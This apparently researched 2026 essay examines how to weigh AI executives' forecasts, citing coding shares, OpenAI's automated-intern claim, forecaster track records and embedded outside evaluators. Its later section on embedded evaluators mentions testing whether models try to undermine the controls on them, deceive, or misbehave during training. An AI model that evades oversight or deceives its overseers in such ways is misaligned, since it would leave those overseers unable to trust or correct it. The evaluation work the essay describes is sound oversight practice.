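A listener who dismissed the forecast would still have been further off than one who believed it. Claude's share rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to at least 80% by May 2026. Amodei's forecast of 90% was off by at most 10 points, while someone who cut it in half would have been at least 35 points too low. The change took more than twice as long as Amodei expected, so it would have helped to discount his date but not his percentage. He also had an advantage over other forecasters, because he ran the company that made the tool and could encourage his staff to use it.

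His more modest prediction from the same event has held up. He expected programmers to keep deciding what a program should do and how its parts fit together. At Anthropic, people still set the goals and review much of the code.

### The automated research intern

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* covers Altman's post announcing the goal. He also promised a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 and admitted that OpenAI might "totally fail". The post gave a date for the intern but did not explain what the intern would have to do.

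On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an AI intern. By its definition, people direct the intern and give it clearly specified research tasks, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result itself. It also reported that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't refute the claim, but those tasks were shorter than the "few days" in the definition.

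OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which may have raised the success rates. Agents succeeded at 46% of tasks of two to four hours. If OpenAI had excluded 30 of every 100 such tasks as uncertain (an invented number) and all 30 were failures, the true rate would be 32%. A better test would have outside researchers choose several dozen tasks that take a few days each, then judge the results without knowing whether an agent or a human intern had produced them.

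A news article made another of OpenAI's figures sound more impressive. The company wrote that its research staff used "3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labor". This measures how long the agents ran, and an agent can run for three days without producing anything useful. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the figure correctly but opens by describing it as more than three days of research "output".

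### Were outsiders more accurate?

Outsiders usually have less to gain from high expectations, but they have often underestimated progress on benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting other events. It later checked four of their AI forecasts, on three benchmarks and on when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given about a 25% chance of progress as fast as what occurred, and the superforecasters about 10%. The experts' median date for the gold medal was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

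FRI found the same tendency in a newer panel, concluding in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A forecaster who rejected company claims in favor of the expert median would therefore have become less accurate about benchmarks.

People who study the companies closely have been surprised too. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected AI to speed up research substantially. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before.

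Greenblatt may have been closer than that comparison suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. According to Infobae, METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

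On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system (AGI) moved from around 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026. The date stayed about six years ahead, so the change does not mean that forecasters thought progress had slowed. When a year passes without AGI, forecasters can rule out that year, and the median moves later even if they have learned nothing else. Nobody can yet say whether these forecasts were too early or too late.

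### Better models and disappointed businesses

AI may gain a predicted ability without having the predicted effect on businesses. In two forecasts made within five months, Altman was right that AI would produce new insights in 2026, but the changes he thought agents might bring to companies' output in 2025 were hard to find outside programming.

Anthropic's figures suggest that large gains in one task become smaller gains overall. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company says is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude's help. By October, METR estimated that the models themselves were improving roughly twice as fast. The measures cover different periods and people, but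 the gain is smaller in those closer to the company's goal. One reason is that people have to review the code, which has become a bottleneck.

People can report that AI tools sped them up when the tools slowed them down. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but programmers' impressions are still weak evidence of how fast they work.

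On 2 July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that the development of AI agents over the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", according to a recording described in *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026), a Reuters story published by Aaj TV. Meta was planning to spend as much as $145 billion on AI infrastructure that year, which gave him a strong reason to sound confident, so the admission went against his interest.

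The remark was also useful to him, however. In May, Meta had laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved some 7,000 people to AI teams, and he was explaining to unhappy employees why the new structure had not paid off. Blaming slow technology was more comfortable than blaming poor management, although he also admitted to mistakes in the reorganisation. METR and the AI Security Institute had measured large gains in the best models that spring, so he may have been describing how well Meta used agents more than how good the agents were. For shareholders, the remark is good evidence that executives had expected savings too soon, and weaker evidence about AI progress in general.

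Zuckerberg predicted that Meta would see more significant benefits within three to six months, a deadline that falls between October 2026 and January 2027. He did not say how to measure the benefits.

### Weighing a new statement

A reader can assess a new claim by first identifying its audience and what the speaker stands to gain. She can then ask what the speaker would have said if the truth were different, look for something the speaker gave up that fits the claim, and check whether anyone independent has measured the same thing. OpenAI's statement of 6 September that it was "making strong progress" toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a good claim to test this way.

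OpenAI addressed the statement to the public and governments, and said it wanted an informed debate. Investors and recruits also read it, and OpenAI was trying to raise money that month. Strong progress would impress nearly all of these readers more than weak progress, though some officials might respond with stricter rules.

OpenAI would probably have called its progress strong even if the project had been going slowly, so by the Bayes calculation the phrase should hardly change anyone's estimate. OpenAI also repeated the March 2028 date, which is a little more informative because a company that had fallen far behind could have stopped mentioning it.

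By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was running agents that used more than $600 of computing power a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI could have used those chips to serve customers, so its managers evidently find the agents valuable. But an agent can be worth that much as an assistant and still be far from replacing the researcher, and high-level planning remained a minimal part of what these agents did.

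Nobody outside OpenAI has measured how much its agents speed up its research. The nearest substitute is METR's study of Anthropic, a competitor with similar technology. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and the 12 months end well before March 2028. A reader could therefore reasonably accept that agents do much of OpenAI's routine research and still barely change their estimate for March 2028.

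### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent measurement is often missing, but the leading developers have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators have access to models before release and, depending on the terms, to training records and staff. Traditional testers often saw only a finished model shortly before its launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these late tests could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.

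Anthropic has given the broader access so far. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would get "employee-like access". The Reuters story *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, carried by CNA, reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

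METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic began before this arrangement and is separate from it, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat. The study shows what outsiders can learn with good access, but Anthropic's redactions show how little of the evidence they may be able to share.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, is a more doubtful choice. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

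OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour.

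Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and many researchers think these terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

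*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms, which give OpenAI some control over what the public learns from its staff. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

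All of this is voluntary. Several developers also pledged at the White House in September to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the pledge has no legal force. The OpenAI assessments focus on whether models behave safely and whether the company would notice if they didn't. They could reveal an understated danger, but they are not designed to check a claim of "strong progress" or a forecast for 2028.

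Embedded evaluators could check forecasts with little extra work. Before a large training run, a company could give them a sealed prediction of the new model's scores and state how much computing power it planned to use. The evaluators would publish the prediction and the result together after the run, even if the company abandoned the model. After several runs, outsiders would know how accurate the company's private predictions were and could compare them with its executives' public statements.
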